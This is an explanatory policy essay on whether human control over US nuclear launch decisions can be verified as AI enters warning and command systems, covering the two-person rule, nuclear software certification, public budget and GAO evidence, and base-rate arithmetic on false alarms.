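In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it doesn't provide for inspections or an exchange of records. It covers the decision but doesn't mention the information used to make it. Each government has since made a similar commitment separately. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control said that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that relevant weapons must stay under human control.

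Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made their own statements on human control of nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and weren't actively discussing how to enforce the principle. Talks may have begun since then. The Senate committee also wants a briefing on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026).

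Foreign inspectors would be hard to satisfy because the diagrams that could show them how an order reaches a missile could also show an enemy how to block the order.

### The safety checks that already exist

The military's existing safety system for nuclear weapons is the best working model for checking these promises. Three parts of it are relevant here.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical parts and codes. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An auditor can check compliance with access logs, training records and surprise inspections. The rule doesn't apply to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

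Before crews use an aircraft, a loading vehicle or a piece of software with nuclear weapons, the Air Force must certify that it meets safety requirements. The Air Force keeps a list of certified items, and significant changes can require a new certification. This resembles the version check for the invented munition, but nuclear inspectors have been doing it for decades.

The third part is independent software analysis. Air Force manual 91-119 sets safety criteria for software in nuclear weapon systems. For the most critical software, the Air Force uses a process called nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which a team from outside the developer's organisation looks for errors or hidden code that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. The team can study the design, read the code and feed it inputs that the developer never expected. (The Air Force revises these manuals,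 so check the current edition before relying on their categories or scope.)

An independent team doesn't share the developer's incentive to get the software accepted. Such a team is the most obvious omission from the checks on the invented munition, where the company wrote the abort software and the Army tested only its output. The team's work takes time, and even a small change to the software can mean repeating part of the analysis.

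These checks are meant to stop accidents, theft and launches without a valid order. They don't establish that a valid order was a good idea. If a faulty warning convinced the president to order an attack, the order could still go through software that had passed every test to crews who followed every rule.

### Machine learning in a certified system

A machine-learning component that controlled a critical function would still be software, so the existing criteria ought to apply, but they would be hard to meet. A reviewer can read 20,000 lines of ordinary code and work out what happens if a message arrives twice, whereas a neural network with 50 million weights has no line to check for that. The current manuals may have special criteria for such components, but this is unconfirmed.

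American warhead designers work to a 1968 standard that requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. By the rule used earlier for clean tests, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion trials, so testing alone can't establish it. Engineers therefore rely on simple physical barriers whose behaviour they can analyse, such as a switch that closes only after a particular coded signal, and use test results to support that analysis.

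An obvious safeguard is to keep machine learning disconnected from anything that can arm or fire a weapon. Suppose a program estimates whether a reported missile launch is real. Engineers could connect it only to a display, through hardware that passes data in one direction. An auditor could then use the wiring diagram, the interface documents and an inspection of the equipment to confirm that the program's output can't reach the launch system electronically, without having to understand the program. But the president might still believe the output and order a launch because of it.

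It is also unconfirmed whether warning software gets the same independent analysis as software that controls a weapon. If it doesn't, extending the analysis to it would be a sensible first step. Reviewers would then have to look for errors that could make a false alarm look like a real attack, as well as code that could cause an unauthorised launch.

### What outsiders can learn

Congress has deliberately made NC3 programmes hard to study. One of the 2017 laws on CustomsMobile required the defense secretary to have a classification guide issued for each programme, to protect sensitive information from public disclosure. Another shows that some NC3 information is held in special access programmes, which restrict it to named people. A congressional aide with an ordinary top secret clearance may therefore be unable to see a particular file.

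In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. Pentagon research budgets have included lines with titles such as "Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network", which covers the links that carry orders to the forces. As with conventional weapons, such titles don't show whether the software uses AI.

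Certification sometimes has its own budget line. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists a fiscal 2027 request of $22.3 million for certifying the F-35 fighter to carry nuclear bombs. An outsider can conclude from this that certification work is under way, but cannot tell what the reviewers found.

Solicitations can be more specific, though they need careful reading. If a buyer requested "automated anomaly detection" for a strategic radio network, that might mean an alarm for broken equipment or software to determine which messages are genuine. The second would bear directly on section 1638, because it involves validating orders. An outsider could look for a later amendment or a published answer to a bidder's question that clarifies which was meant.

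GAO's public reports are often a better source. In 2016 it reported that a system for sending messages to nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer and used eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force later replaced. Its 1981 report covered false warnings at NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack had appeared on live displays, and in June 1980 a faulty chip had produced false missile counts. Both times, officers checked the sensors directly and found no attack. When GAO's full report is classified, a short public version may still list the recommendations. A recommendation about software testing that stays open for years is worth asking about.

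Testimony is useful mainly for learning what officials intend. A commander who says that a human will always decide is restating the policy. A member of Congress could also ask how many machine-learning components the warning system contains, or when officers last received a false warning in an exercise. The commander might refuse to answer in public, but would find it harder to claim in a closed session that nobody keeps this information.

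| Question | Public evidence | What cleared staff could check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the department buying? | Budget titles, contract announcements | Functions and software versions |
| Does it use machine learning? | Occasionally a solicitation or testimony | Component lists and design files |
| Can AI output reach a launch system? | Almost none | Wiring diagrams and interface documents |
| Did an independent team analyse it? | Sometimes a certification budget | The analysis and any unresolved findings |
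| Do officers question false warnings? | Official assurances and old incidents | Exercise records and warning-centre logs |

Congress could improve the public record without publishing secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a section of the fiscal 2026 act that requires annual Air Force reports on the B-21 bomber, with costs and milestones in six-month steps, and a GAO assessment of whether the reports are good enough. None of the nuclear provisions in that overview concerns AI. Congress could require similar reports and GAO assessments for AI in nuclear command, control and communications, with a public summary that gives only the number of components and whether an independent team has analysed each one.

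The existing two-yearly report on the U.S. nuclear arsenal and its command and control system could include a paragraph on AI with little extra work. Section 1520 of the committee's bill in the U.S. Senate would modify the report and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, extend it to 2033. The changes the Center describes concern the workforce and cost estimates.

### The flying command post

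The Air Force's large NC3 contract for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center shows how much the public record reveals. The aircraft will replace the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which leaders could direct nuclear forces if an attack destroyed command centres on the ground. The contract covers much more than software, but the aircraft's value depends on its computers and radios.

The new aircraft has its own line in the Air Force research budget, so researchers can track the yearly funding requests. In April 2024 the Air Force awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract worth about $13 billion, with work running to 2036. According to the Pentagon's announcement, the contract covers development aircraft, production aircraft, ground systems and early support. An outsider can therefore identify the buyer, the main company, the approximate price and the general type of product.

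According to news reports, the Air Force dropped Boeing from the competition in December 2023 after the two sides failed to agree on data rights and other terms. This suggests that the Air Force wanted the technical files it would need to maintain and change the aircraft. Those files could also help an auditor, but it is unconfirmed which ones Sierra Nevada must deliver.

The announcement didn't describe any AI, and it is unconfirmed whether the aircraft will use it to sort warnings, route messages or advise commanders. Subcontract reports are unlikely to settle this, so outsiders can only guess whether the Pentagon is putting AI on its "doomsday plane".

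An auditor with security clearance could start with a list of every program that interprets a warning, recommends a response or handles an order. For each program, the file should show whether it uses machine learning, where its output goes, who analysed it independently and what the crew does if it fails. If a program only displays a recommended response, the auditor would also ask what else is on the screen and how the crew practises disagreeing with the recommendation.

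Congress may soon have another chance to ask for the software list. Judging by its heading, section 136 of the Senate committee's bill would withhold money until the department reports on its plan to acquire an "Airborne Command Post capability". The heading doesn't show whether this means the same aircraft, but the committee could ask for the list either way.

### Whether the president would really be deciding

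Existing controls on nuclear weapons are strong, probably stronger than those on any other weapon in this field. No computer has the president's authority, crews act only on an authenticated order, and several people have to cooperate before a missile leaves the ground. The safety analysis also gives good reason to believe that a software fault alone won't launch one. Many officials would say that these controls already guarantee a human decision.

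These controls protect against a machine that acts without the president. Warning and advice raise a different worry, that the president would act for reasons supplied mostly by a machine. The president would be a bit like the operator of the hypothetical munition, who has a ranked list and a few seconds. Later controls wouldn't catch a false warning, because crews check whether an order is authentic and normally can't know whether the warning behind it was true.

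A simple calculation shows why a very accurate warning program could still mislead people. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. An invented program never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

With one sensor, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. If a second, independent sensor had the same false alarm rate, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a double alarm would be real about 99.9 percent of the time. This is why the military wants two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before believing it.

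Suppose that the same AI model processes the data from both warning systems, and that half of the false alarms on one also appear on the other. An alarm from both systems would then be real only about one time in six, but the officers would still see two confirmations. All these numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. An auditor should find out whether apparently separate warnings share a model, training data or a supplier.

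If a crisis raised the chance of attack that day to one in 100, the single alarm would be right about 99 percent of the time, and officers would have good reason to take it seriously. A false alarm would be hardest to recognise on such a day. In 1983, a very tense year, a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A program that had already processed the evidence and displayed "97 percent" might have made that judgment harder.

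AI could also help. It might recognise the sunlight or test data that caused false alarms in older systems. If it cut a three-minute analysis to one minute, a president who now has six minutes to decide would have eight. The extra time helps only if people use it to think, and the military could instead use it to start the response sooner.

Supporters of the existing system can also point out that the president doesn't have to respond before the missiles land, because American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could respond later. Being able to wait is the best protection against a false warning, whatever software produced it. But a president who waits may lose the land-based missiles, so there is still pressure to decide early.

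The existing controls seem to be good evidence that humans control execution, but weak evidence that they exercise independent judgment beforehand. Better evidence would have to come from exercises, as it does for the munition. Evaluators could give warning officers false alarms without telling them which exercises contained any, and record whether they looked at the raw sensor data, asked for another source or repeated the program's score to the next person. The exercise network would have to be physically separate from the live one, because in 1979 exercise data entered NORAD's live warning system and looked like a real attack.

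The small number of tests would limit what the results can show. If officers rejected 20 false alarms out of 20, the true rate at which they accept them could still be as high as 14 percent. Presidents seldom take part in such exercises, and a stand-in may be braver or more cautious than the president would be. An auditor can still check whether the briefing identifies which facts came from AI, whether anyone on the call has the job of arguing that the warning is false, and whether the president's options include "wait".
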